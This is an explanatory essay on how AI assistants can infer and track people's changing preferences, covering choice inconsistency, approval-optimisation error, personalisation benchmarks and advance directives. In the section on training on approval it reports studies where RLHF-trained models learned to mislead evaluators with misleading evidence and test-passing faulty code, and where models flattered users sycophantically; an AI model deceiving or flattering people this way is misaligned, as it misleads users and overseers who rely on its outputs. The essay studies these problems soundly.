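Some participants relied on fewer details of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, in which case an assistant should discount their later choices. Or they may have been working out which details mattered to them, in which case it should trust the later choices over the earlier ones. An assistant can't tell which happened from the choices alone.

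In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty people about how they make such decisions, including a version of the hard pair above. One found the choice so difficult that they settled on years of life gained and chose patient B. Another decided that the advantages and disadvantages cancelled out, and gave the kidney to A because A had waited longer. A third also chose A, reasoning that ten more years could let a dependent child grow up, but expected to lose sleep over the decision.

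Four of the twenty participants changed their opinions during the conversation. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of how well the patient would live afterwards. Two others reconsidered whether dependants were important when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Six were unsure of their judgements. Most participants liked the idea of giving each detail a weight, but they could say only which details mattered more, not by how much. Half made judgements that a simple sum of weights cannot represent, such as treating two dependants as no different from one.

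Four participants wanted more information about the patients. If a person imagines a patient as a young child one day and as an adult the next, their answers may differ even though their values have not changed. Some of the inconsistency researchers measure may therefore come from changing guesses about the facts.

### Are values only descriptions?

Some people draw a stronger conclusion from findings like these, that human values are useful descriptions and do not exist as objects in the mind. On this view, "Mara values quiet" summarises what she tends to do. Similarly, a ridge can be described as one mountain with three summits or as three mountains. Neither description is wrong, and better measurements would not settle how many mountains there are. By contrast, a reward function in a program's code exists whether or not anyone describes it.

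The view draws support from experiments in which circumstances affected people's behaviour more than their stated values did. In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson observed seminary students who came across a man lying in their path on the way to give a sermon. About 10% of those in a hurry helped him, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. A description such as "values helping others" would have predicted the behaviour of the unhurried students much better than that of the hurried ones.

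If the view is right, an AI system that searches for a person's true values is looking for something that isn't there.

Inconsistency in hard cases does not show this, because a person can have firm preferences about some options and none about others. The people who wavered over the hard kidney pairs hardly ever wavered over the easy ones. The seminary students don't show that values are unreal either, since those in a hurry also had people waiting for them and may have cared about them as well as the person who needed help. A description of a preference can also be accurate enough to act on. Mara can wish to keep her mornings free whether or not that wish exists as a separate object in her brain, just as a ridge has the same height however many mountains a walker counts along it.

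The easy pairs support only part of this reply, though. They were easy because nearly every detail favoured the same patient. They show that people firmly favour the patient with more years of life or the longer wait when little counts against that choice, but not that people have a settled rate for trading years of life against years of waiting. Mara may be just as firm that she wants less traffic, lower rent and a thriving shop for her friend, yet have no settled view of a plan that would give her some of these at the expense of others.

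### Agreement without understanding

Suppose Mara now decides that her rent matters more than anything else in the plan. She has settled what she wants, but she may still agree to something she would not endorse if she knew its effects, perhaps only because a leaflet promises cheaper homes. She would soon notice a badly timed meeting, but the plan's effect on her rent might take ten years to appear, and she may never learn what the rent would have been without it.

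The gap between agreement and endorsement grows when a system searches for whatever will get the most agreement. Suppose the assistant drafts many responses to the council and sends the one that it predicts Mara will like best. Let V be how strongly she would endorse a draft if she understood it, measured from the average draft. The predicted score is

P = V + E,

where E is everything else that affects the prediction. It includes the assistant's mistakes about what she will say, and also her own mistakes, such as liking a draft because it sounds confident.

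If V and E are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_V² and σ_E², then the average endorsement of drafts with predicted score p is

p × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²).

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a draft that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better on average. If the error variance is three times the variance in quality, the fraction is one quarter, and the same draft is only 1 point better on average. This happens even if the assistant is unbiased. Its errors average zero over all the drafts, but the highest-scoring drafts tend to be ones it scored too high.

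The table shows what to expect when the assistant picks the best of several independent drafts, with σ_V set to 1.

| Drafts searched | Predicted, equal variances | Real | Predicted, error variance three times larger | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 1.9 |

Searching more drafts still helps Mara, because the real value of the chosen draft keeps rising, but the gap between its estimated and real value grows too. With the larger errors, the top-rated of 100 drafts has an estimated value of 5.0 but a real value of only 1.3. If she could instead attend a public meeting reliably worth 3, the assistant would wrongly advise her to send the draft.

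In principle, the assistant could correct for this by multiplying each score by the right fraction. To find that fraction, it would have to know how strongly she endorses some of the drafts after understanding them. Comparing its predictions with her immediate reactions would measure only its errors in predicting what she will say, so even an assistant that predicted her agreement perfectly would still favor drafts that she agrees with by mistake.

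The assumptions are also optimistic. If the assistant can make any draft more appealing by sounding confident, it can increase E without limit while V stays the same. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, a search over many drafts may find one whose score is almost entirely error.

### Training on approval

Developers already build systems that search for what people are predicted to approve of. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, train a recommender on a simulated user. A language model first learns how people respond to what they see, using records from a short-video platform. The recommender then proposes several items for the same person, and the language model predicts a rating from 1 to 5 for each. Training makes the recommender more likely to propose the items with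 above-average predicted ratings. If the predicted ratings for four items are 5, 4, 4 and 3, the recommender learns to favour the first item and avoid the last.

The method has practical advantages because real feedback is slow to collect, and showing someone one video changes how they respond to the next, so a platform can't test several on the same person in the same state. Li and colleagues report that a small recommender trained this way matched or outperformed much larger language models at identifying the item a user preferred. That test doesn't measure whether people are later glad of the recommendations. The search would also favour any item the simulator overrated.

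Chatbot training can have the same weakness, as a 2024 experiment shows. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval to answer questions about long passages and write programs, and asked people to check the work within a few minutes. People approved of more answers after training, but the models were no better at the tasks. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24% for the reading questions and 18% for the programs. The models learned to present misleading evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to run. These models were small by current standards, but the evaluators struggled because they lacked time and knowledge, and people will still lack both when models improve.

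*Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI systems to tell people what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward, which may have weakened its safeguards against sycophancy. Users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results.

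*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the actions involved deception. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its responses as better and trusted it more. A developer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the sycophantic model, but the ratings cannot show whether the participants would have endorsed its advice after hearing the other person's side.

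### Abstain, ask, argue or deliberate

If an assistant can't treat predicted agreement as Mara's preference, the simplest alternative is to abstain. It could leave the council's form blank or truthfully report that she is undecided. This is reasonable if she has no view and doesn't want to form one, but the council will then decide without her. Some decisions also don't allow abstention, such as choosing which patient receives a donated kidney.

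The assistant could ask Mara more than once. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating important questions on different days, though they think asking once may be enough when people have clear preferences. Slovic's experiments suggest changing the form of the question too. The assistant might ask whether Mara would choose the tram over a lower levy, and a few days later ask how much she would pay for it. Conflicting answers would show that the matter is unsettled, and averaging them would not settle it. The assistant could show her the conflict and let her think about it. This takes her time, so it makes sense only for questions that matter enough.

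Even a single question may create the preference it is meant to reveal. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that when an option people chose is secretly swapped for another, they sometimes come to like the new one more, at least for the next few seconds. Suppose the assistant has wrongly recorded that Mara supports the tram and asks her to confirm it. She may accept the mistake, think of reasons for it and adopt the opinion the assistant invented. Asking what she thinks without mentioning what it recorded would be safer, although the wording of the question could still influence her answer.

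Presenting both sides is more useful when the difficulty is factual. The assistant could give her the best argument that taller buildings lower rents and the best argument that they don't. She would no longer depend on the council's leaflet, but she would still have to judge between the arguments and might pick the better written one. If one side has much stronger evidence, giving both equal space would mislead her. And if the assistant chose the arguments by how much it expected her to like them, it would again be searching for approval.

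Helping Mara deliberate can address both difficulties if the assistant handles them separately. Slovic, with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein, recommended breaking complex environmental decisions into parts and asking people how much each part matters. They wanted survey designers to be "architects" who help build a defensible view, not "archaeologists" who uncover an existing one. Mara could decide how much she cares about noise, her commute, her rent and her friend's shop, while the assistant finds out how specialists expect the plan to affect each.

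The interviews about kidneys suggest that she will not be able to give exact weights, but she may not need to. If she thinks her rent matters between two and four times as much as her commute, the assistant can check whether the plan is the better choice across that whole range. If it is, the uncertainty doesn't affect her answer. If the plan is better at four but not at two, she knows which comparison to think about further.

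Nobody can check the result against a preference Mara had beforehand. Slovic says of such decisions that "truth ultimately resides in the process", which leaves open what makes a process good. He describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's discussion of doctors who help patients choose a treatment. If patients form their preferences during the conversation, the doctor helps construct them. MacLean argues that doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offers no simple rules for it. An assistant would face the same difficulty with Mara, because it would choose which facts to show her, in what order, and when to end the discussion. If it ended the discussion as soon as she agreed with its prediction, it would be selecting for agreement again.

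## Preferences that change after the record was made

Even if Mara reaches a considered view of the city plan, she may not hold it for long. She spent two years having late dinners at loud restaurants, but her taste seems to have changed since she had a baby.

### Four explanations of an early dinner

Suppose Mara, who usually books late dinners, books a table near home for six o'clock one Friday. This may be random inconsistency, and on another Friday she would have booked a late table. Her situation may have changed, perhaps because she could not find a babysitter, though she likes late dinners as much as ever. She may have learned that early dinners would always have suited her better, having hardly ever tried one. Or her preference may have changed, and she no longer enjoys the noise she used to like.

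A single booking fits all four explanations, but they call for different responses. If the booking was random, the assistant should carry on as before. If she had no babysitter, it should keep the old preference and add a condition to it. If she has learned or changed, it should book early tables from now on. Further observations can help separate the explanations.

| Explanations | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second |
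|---|---|---|
| Random or changed situation | Early dinners are as common with a babysitter as without | They happen only when she has no babysitter |
| Random or learning | She goes back and forth as before | She tries a few early dinners, likes them and sticks to them |
| Random or changed preference | Her next bookings are mostly late | Her next bookings are nearly all early |
| Changed situation or learning | With a babysitter, she books late again | With a babysitter, she still books early, having found that she likes it |
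| Changed situation or changed preference | With a babysitter, she enjoys a loud place as much as ever | With a babysitter, she goes to a loud place and wants to leave |
| Learning or changed preference | She already enjoyed the few early dinners she had before the baby | She disliked those dinners and enjoys the same kind now |

The last pair is the hardest to tell apart, because Mara may never have had an early dinner before the baby. Some economists doubt that the two differ much. George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed in 1977 that tastes are stable, and that apparent changes in taste come from accumulated experience with a good. Who is right makes no difference to the next booking, but it does affect how the assistant should read the old ones. They were good evidence of what Mara wanted at the time if her preference has since changed, but they never showed what suited her best if she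 was still learning.

### How often events change preferences

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks to find out how often life events change what people want. Participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. Each time, they described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, listed six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated each on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later, they rated the same six again.

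Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that went ahead and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this standard (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). This share depends heavily on the three-point threshold. It would be 45.7% with a threshold of two points and 6.6% with a threshold of four.

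Some of this movement may be random inconsistency. People's ratings probably also change in uneventful fortnights, and Li and colleagues report no comparison with one. Participants had also picked six preferences that they expected the event to affect. For both reasons, 17.5% may overstate how often an event changes a typical preference. The sample was unusual too, since nearly all participants were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

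### Changes that nobody states

HorizonBench tests whether language models notice such changes. Its users are simulated, because researchers can't tell from real conversations when or why a preference changed. For each of 360 users, a language model writes six months of conversation with an assistant, about 4,300 turns on average. Now and then a life event changes two to five related preferences. The user mentions the event without saying what they now prefer, although their new preferences sometimes show in later conversations. The model being tested is then given five replies to something the user has said and must pick the one that suits the user now. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

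One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she likes the assistant to comfort her with stories and imagery. By November, after a series of events that includes a fire at the restaurant and a national heritage award, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". The correct reply gives her three steps, while the reply based on her earlier preference asks her to picture a lone advocate walking through the city at dawn.

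Each question had four wrong replies, so evenly spread errors would put 25% on the outdated one. All 25 models in the main test exceeded that share, with an average of 29.2%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing.

Scores below chance result from how Li and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only those that five models all got wrong without seeing the user's history. This removed questions that a model could answer without knowing the user, but left many in which the most appealing reply is wrong. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would misjudge a real person.

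The evidence that models have a special difficulty with change is also weaker than the overall result suggests. The models were right about 27.9% of unchanged preferences and 25.1% of changed ones, so most of the difficulty had nothing to do with change. The excess of outdated replies came almost entirely from the histories written by OpenAI's o3, where they made up 38.2% of errors. In the histories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, they made up 25.7% and 24.6%, about what an even spread would give. The small gap in accuracy between changed and unchanged preferences is better supported, since it appeared in all three sets of histories and for all 25 models.

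### Why better memory did not help

Developers often treat long-term personalisation as a memory problem and give the model a few relevant passages instead of the whole history. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 52.1% of the questions about changed preferences correctly with the full history, but between 40.3% and 42.8% with ten turns selected by keywords, similarity of meaning or recency. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for turns drawn at random, because a conversation about a fire, for example, doesn't resemble a request for encouragement.

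Li and colleagues then ran a more direct test on two newer models that were not among the 25. They used 200 questions about changed preferences and varied what the models read before answering.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's own notes on those conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |
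| The relevant conversations, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing everything irrelevant did not help, so difficulty finding the evidence was not the models' main problem. Taking notes made the models do worse, even though they were told to record any preference that had changed and why. A model can record a change only if it has inferred it. Adding one sentence in which the user stated their current preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon.

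Even after that sentence, GPT-6 Astra was wrong about half the time, so it must also have had trouble recognising which reply fitted a preference the user had just stated. Some of the replies were unclear. When the two models read one reply at a time, they identified the preference behind it about 82% of the time.

The test uses simulated users, which limits what it can show about real ones. A language model generated how each event would change the user's preference, and the test treats that change as the correct answer. Three annotators saw the old preference and what the user had said about the event, and a majority chose the intended new preference for 52 of 60 questions. But they were guessing the most plausible change in a fictional person, and a real restaurant owner might still want to be encouraged with stories after a fire.

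Changed preferences are also unusually common in the test. They are the subject of 59% of its questions, whereas most events in the human study did not change preferences by the researchers' standard. An assistant trained to do well on the test might be too quick to assume that Mara's preferences had changed. The human ratings also may not be a good guide to the simulated preferences, because they covered matters like food, daily routines and risk, while many of the simulated ones concern how an assistant should talk about emotional problems or tell a story.

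### People who are still learning

The simulated users in HorizonBench always know what they prefer, but real people often have to find out by trying things. Someone who has just moved to a city tries many restaurants before settling on a few. An assistant that assumed she already knew what she wanted would count each disappointing visit as evidence that she liked the restaurant.

People's experiments can also reveal preferences that their settled habits do not. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example in which one action usually produces an apple and another usually produces a banana, but each sometimes produces the other fruit. An extreme version would be a vending machine with two buttons that each give either fruit half the time. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour one button, so their choices don't show which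 fruit they like. But if a newcomer who doesn't know this presses the left button, gets a banana and then tries the right one, she probably wanted an apple.

Suppose newcomers press the same button again 80% of the time after getting the fruit they like, and 20% of the time after getting the other. An observer who initially had no idea which fruit she liked should then be 80% confident that she prefers apples. If the machine were reliable, the experienced user's presses would reveal more, because each would be a clear choice of fruit.

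The observer gains this information only by taking into account that she is learning. Giles and Chan simulated people moving around a small grid, with 25 possible sets of preferences, so each began with a probability of 4%. After watching 181 attempts, an observer who mistook a learner for an expert gave the true preferences a probability only slightly above 4%. An observer who mistook an expert for a learner did about as badly. Observers who knew that the person was learning, but were wrong about how, usually did much better. For one kind of learner, they gave the true preferences a probability of at least 20% under most of the assumptions tested.

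Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove what an observer can and cannot work out in general. They mention a film service whose user explores several genres before deciding that she likes thrillers most. Let R(a) be the reward she gets from genre a. After T choices, her regret (the reward she missed) is

Regret = T × R(best genre) − Σ R(a_t).

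She is a *no-regret learner* if her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as T grows.

The service can then find her favourite genre almost as well as she can, just by assuming it is the one she chose last time. It repeats each of her mistakes one step later, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total regret exceeds hers by at most 1.

But the service may never learn anything else about the viewer's tastes. Suppose she watches a thriller every time. She may like only thrillers, or she may like every genre equally and have no reason to switch. She has no regret in either case, and the record is identical, so any estimate of her rewards must be substantially wrong in at least one of them, however much data the service collects. If no thrillers are available one evening, the service can't tell whether to suggest a comedy or suggest nothing.

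The service can do better if she sometimes chooses a genre she likes less, in the proportions given by the noisy-choice formula, and if her own estimates of the rewards approach the truth. The frequencies of her choices then reveal the differences between rewards. Mara's weekday dinners show how this works. With β at 0.5, she went to the Thai place 80% of the time and the pizzeria 18%, which implies a difference in reward of

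log(0.80 / 0.18) / 0.5 ≈ 3.

This matches the rewards of 8 and 5 that produced those percentages. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method's average error shrinks as the record grows, as long as the person learns fast enough and has tried every option.

All these results assume that the person's true preferences stay fixed while she learns about them. Under that assumption, her early mistakes matter less as the record gets longer. If her preferences change, old evidence may be misleading even though she made no mistake at the time.

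### Noticing a change and deciding what to forget

An assistant could give less weight to all evidence as it ages, as Shaikh and colleagues' program does with decay factors. But this discounts old evidence whether or not the person's preferences have changed. Newer methods look for signs of change in how the person responds.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, PAHF, that asks a question before acting if its notes contain nothing relevant, and revises its notes if the user objects to what it did. In the paper's example, Kate tells the agent on the first day that she likes Coke. The next day she is sleepy, the agent brings Coke, and she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but by then she would rather have coffee. After the second day, the agent should keep its note about Coke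 for other occasions, because only Kate's situation had changed. After the third, it should replace its note about tea, because her preference had changed. The agent can learn which kind of change occurred from what Kate says, but not from a low rating.

Liang and colleagues had agents learn the tastes of simulated users, then changed those tastes and let the agents keep learning. The table shows how often the agents then succeeded without further help.

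| Agent | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Has no memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Does both (PAHF) | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask beforehand did worse than an agent with no memory. Once it had a note about someone's favourite drink, it did not ask which drink to bring, and it kept fetching the old favourite after the preference had changed.

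Liang and colleagues also prove that if an agent never learns from corrections, its mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of tasks. An agent that updates after its first mistake following each preference change makes only about one mistake per change. In the proof, the agent can ask questions only when a case seems ambiguous to it, so the result doesn't cover an assistant that occasionally checks something it feels sure of. The simulated users also pointed out the agent's mistakes whenever it could learn from them, whereas Mara might eat a disappointing dinner and say nothing.

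Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, look for surprising errors instead. Their program chooses one of several replies to show a person, predicts the rating it will get, and compares the prediction with the actual rating. Suppose its errors for Mara have averaged 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It predicts that she will rate a reply 0.8, but she rates it 0.3. This error of 0.5 is far above her average, so the program becomes less certain about replies with similar features. It also updates her average error to

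0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38,

and while that average is high, it tries more replies whose ratings it is unsure of. The purpose is to forget selectively. If Mara used to like short, formal replies and now wants long, formal ones, the program should doubt what it learned about length and keep what it learned about formality.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on 1,500 people's ratings of replies from 21 language models. After the initial training, they reversed the ratings given by half the people, so that their favorite replies became their least favorite. PEARL's choices then had an average rating of 0.641. A program that never updated scored 0.541, about the same as choosing at random. A program that kept learning but had no special mechanism for exploring or forgetting scored 0.601. The best program that kept only its most recent data scored 0.560, because it also discarded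 useful data about the people whose ratings had not changed.

When nobody's ratings changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and the program that simply kept learning scored 0.684, so watching for change lowered the score very little. When three-quarters of people's ratings changed, the program that never updated fell to 0.480, well below random choice.

Reversing all of someone's ratings is an extreme change that doesn't directly test the case PEARL was designed for, in which a person changes her mind about length but not formality. PEARL also can't determine why a rating was surprising. It increases its uncertainty after about 40% of interactions, so it probably often reacts to ordinary inconsistency. Each increase is small, which limits the damage.

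A program can also adapt without testing whether preferences have changed. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) describes a program that summarises product reviews using weights for what a shopper cares about, such as durability and price. If she rates a summary higher than usual, the program raises the weights of whatever the summary emphasised, and if she rates it lower, the program reduces them. The paper measures change by adding up the sizes of the changes in her true weights, so if durability falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and price rises from 0.3 to 0.5, her preferences have moved by 0.4. This method should work well for gradual change, but after a sudden change the program may produce several bad summaries before it catches up.

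### When to ask

All three methods can detect a change only from Mara's response to something they have already done. Life events can give an earlier warning. The models in HorizonBench were poor at inferring what a user wanted after an event, but they did better when the user stated it. Mara's assistant can get the same information by asking her.

A rough calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose each event has a 17.5% chance of changing her preferences, and that a change affects k of six related preferences. If all six are equally likely to be affected, the chance that one event changes a given preference is 0.175 × k/6. After n independent events, the chance that the preference is out of date is

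1 − (1 − 0.175 × k/6)ⁿ.

In the human study, k ranged from two to five and averaged 2.61.

| Events since she last confirmed it | k = 2 | k = 2.61 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 8% | 15% |
| 2 | 11% | 15% | 27% |
| 3 | 16% | 21% | 38% |
| 4 | 21% | 27% | 47% |

Suppose that a question causes Mara one unit of annoyance and a wrong booking causes her five. If P is the chance that the old preference is out of date, relying on it causes 5P units on average, while asking causes one unit, provided that her answer is reliable. Asking is therefore better when 5P > 1, or when P is above 20%. The assistant should ask after three events if k has its average value, after four if k is 2, and after two if k is 5.

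This assumes that the events are independent, so a birth and the parental leave that follows it should probably count as one. The formula also treats a preference that changes and then changes back as out of date, and it ignores any other evidence about what Mara wants. It also assumes that the figures from the human study apply to her, and that a move of three points is about enough to make the old choice wrong. If two points were enough, the chance would be 23% after a single event, based on the study's figures. If it took four points, the assistant could wait for eight events.

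Her answer may be wrong too. If she answers wrongly with probability e, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 5e and the threshold rises to 20% + e. For a decision as difficult as the hard kidney pair, where people departed from their usual choice 14% of the time, the threshold would be 34%. The rule therefore suits restaurants but not the city plan, where her first answer might be little better than the assistant's guess.

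It makes sense to ask sooner if Mara is too polite to complain, because the assistant may repeat the same mistake. Ten bad dinners would be a loss of 50 units, which lowers the threshold for asking to 2%, so even one event would justify a question. One question can also cover several preferences. After four events, the chance that at least one has changed something is 1 − 0.825⁴, or 54%, so "Has having a baby changed how you like to eat out?" is probably a better question than six separate ones about noise, distance and so on.

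The assistant should wait until after the event to ask about preferences, because people tend to expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described this tendency in 2003 and called it *projection bias*. Before the birth, Mara might sincerely have said that she would still want late tables in the centre, and been wrong.

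### Forecasting whole populations

A system could also try to forecast changes in preferences. Forecasts are easier to check for populations than for individuals, because some surveys have used the same questions for decades. In the General Social Survey, acceptance of same-sex relationships rose from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o, whose training data predated the 2024 survey, forecast that it would reach 69% that year, but it fell to 55%.

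Language models had looked better in a test on 16 of the survey's questions. They predicted the direction of change between 2010 and 2024 correctly 94% of the time, and their average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a simple baseline. But their training data may have included some of the later results, or discussions of them. The forecast for 2024 is a fairer test, though it is only one case. It suggests that the model had learned to continue a trend but not to predict when it would reverse.

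The fall may not last. It came in a polarised election year, and the survey had changed how it collected answers, so some of the respondents who lowered the figure may have been reacting to that year's politics or to the new format.

Even an accurate forecast would be weak evidence about Mara. A net fall of seven points could mean that seven people in a hundred changed their minds, or that twenty changed in one direction and thirteen in the other. An assistant that adjusted everyone's recorded views to follow the trend would be wrong about the people who had not changed their minds, and more wrong about those who had moved the other way.

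## Whether earlier or later preferences should count

Suppose Mara's assistant has correctly inferred that she used to want late dinners at loud restaurants and now wants early ones near home. It still has to decide which preference to follow, and better predictions won't help, because it has already identified both. The choice is easy for dinner, since her current preferences are the ones she will have when she eats. It is harder when a person has said in advance which preference to follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of a user with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that instruction and order her fast food.

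### Four preferences to choose from

The assistant could hold the user to her original instruction. People give such instructions because they expect to be tempted, and an assistant that dropped them at the first complaint would not help them resist. But this rule ignores how much a person may have changed. If Mara had vowed as a student of nineteen never to live outside the city centre, and she now has a baby, an assistant that still hid every flat in the suburbs would be imposing wishes she may no longer have.

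Following a person's present preference respects her as she is now, when she can object. She knows most about her current life, and she is the one who gets what the assistant chooses, such as dinner. But the present may be a bad time to ask. After a row with her manager, Mara might tell the assistant at midnight to send her resignation, mean it, and be horrified the next morning.

A person looking back knows how a choice turned out, which is a reason for an assistant to serve her later preference. Mara hated her first swimming lessons and is now glad that her parents ignored her complaints. But people often come to like whatever they have. Suppose an assistant accepts a job in Lisbon for Mara without asking, and a year later she has friends there and would not go back. If it had declined the job, she might have been just as glad to have stayed. If she would approve of either choice afterwards,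 her later preference can't guide the assistant, and relying on it would justify never consulting her.

The last possibility is to count what she would endorse on reflection. This handles midnight resignations and unread cancellation clauses well, because it sets aside anger and ignorance. But nobody can observe what a person would decide if she were ideally informed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* mentions the philosopher Roderick Firth, who held in 1952 that an ideal observer would have to be omniscient. Reflection also has to start from something the person already cares about. Before the baby, Mara might have concluded after long thought that her career should come first, and she might now conclude the opposite, without making a mistake of fact or logic either time. The problem is worse for someone who can no longer reflect at all, because it is unclear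 whether to imagine her former self reflecting or her present one.

### How long treatment wishes last

An *advance directive* is a document in which a competent person says which treatments they would want if they later became unable to decide. It spares relatives from guessing, which they do poorly. It is also a hard test for any rule about earlier and later preferences, because the person wrote it with the later situation in mind and can no longer revise it.

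An advance directive is most useful if the patient's wishes last. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies with suitable data, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. Preferences were also more stable among seriously ill patients than among older people without a serious illness.

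A later review seems to contradict this, but the two reviews could be describing similar patients. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) covered 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. But the review counted a patient as unstable if an answer changed even once, and some studies asked as many as seven times. If each patient had a 10% chance of changing their answer at each follow-up, 10% would count as unstable after one follow-up and 47% (1 − 0.9⁶) after six.

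Among the 15 best studies, each extra round of questions was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed their preferences, while longer follow-up made no detectable difference. This suggests that preferences wavered more than they drifted steadily, although 15 studies are too few to be sure. Patients' moods and their understanding of their illness seem to contribute. In one study that Murali and colleagues cite, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards wanting aggressive treatment, so the later preference was not always better informed.

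Broad aims, such as comfort, may last longer than a wish to survive. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. The importance they gave to extending life was stable in 61% of them, compared with 86% for being comfortable. A directive that asks for comfort might therefore stay accurate for longer, but it would help doctors less in deciding whether to use a ventilator.

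Murali and colleagues conclude that planning should prepare patients and families to make decisions when they are needed. This is sensible for patients who can still take part, but it does not help with someone who has advanced dementia. The measurements do not help either, because researchers can track a person's preferences only while the person can state them.

### Margo's directive

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed such a patient in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Andrew Firlik, a medical student, had described a woman with Alzheimer's disease named Margo, who turned the pages of mystery novels in no particular order, painted the same picture again and again, and was among the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if Margo had pneumonia that antibiotics would cure, but had signed a document while still competent refusing treatment for any other life-threatening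 illness once she had Alzheimer's.

Dworkin argues that the document is binding. In his view, people have a right to make their own decisions because this lets them shape their lives according to their own character and convictions, not because they always know what is good for them. Margo still has wishes, but they lack the authority of her earlier decision because she has lost the capacity to shape her life in this way. That decision stands because she did not replace it while she was competent.

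Dworkin makes a similar argument about Margo's interests. *Experiential interests* are interests in having enjoyable experiences, such as painting. *Critical interests* concern what makes a life good as a whole by the person's own standards, such as independence or being a good parent. Antibiotics would serve Margo's experiential interests. But if she thought that years of dementia would spoil the life she had made, the antibiotics would damage her critical interests, which Dworkin holds she still has after forgetting them. He allows that there may be other good reasons to treat her, but says that treatment would still violate her autonomy.

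Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in 1995 that doctors should be guided by the interests of the patient in front of them. The younger Margo may have known little about living with dementia, and nobody would have had to inform her before she signed the directive, as a doctor must before an operation. She might have changed her mind if she had known how content she would be. Dresser also doubts that most people think of their lives as wholes that need a fitting end, since many take things as they come. And she takes seriously the view, drawn from the philosopher Derek Parfit, that a patient with very few psychological links to the person who signed the directive may hardly be the same person, in which case the directive is closer to one person's decision about another.

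Dworkin and Dresser disagree about whether an interest can outlast the ability to care about it. Dworkin's position is harder to accept when Margo's case is reversed. If the directive had demanded every possible treatment, and the patient were now in pain and pushing the nurses away, his argument would seem to favour continuing treatment, which few people could bring themselves to do. Dresser's view is harder to accept for a patient who refused meat all her life on moral grounds but now reaches happily for her neighbour's sausages. If only her present interests count, there is no reason not to serve her sausages daily, but many families would feel that they were betraying her.

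People can settle part of this in advance by saying in their directive how strictly to follow it. In 1992, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how much leeway others should have to override their directives about dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's. Of these patients, 39% would allow no leeway and 31% would allow complete leeway, so any single rule would go against the wishes of many of them.

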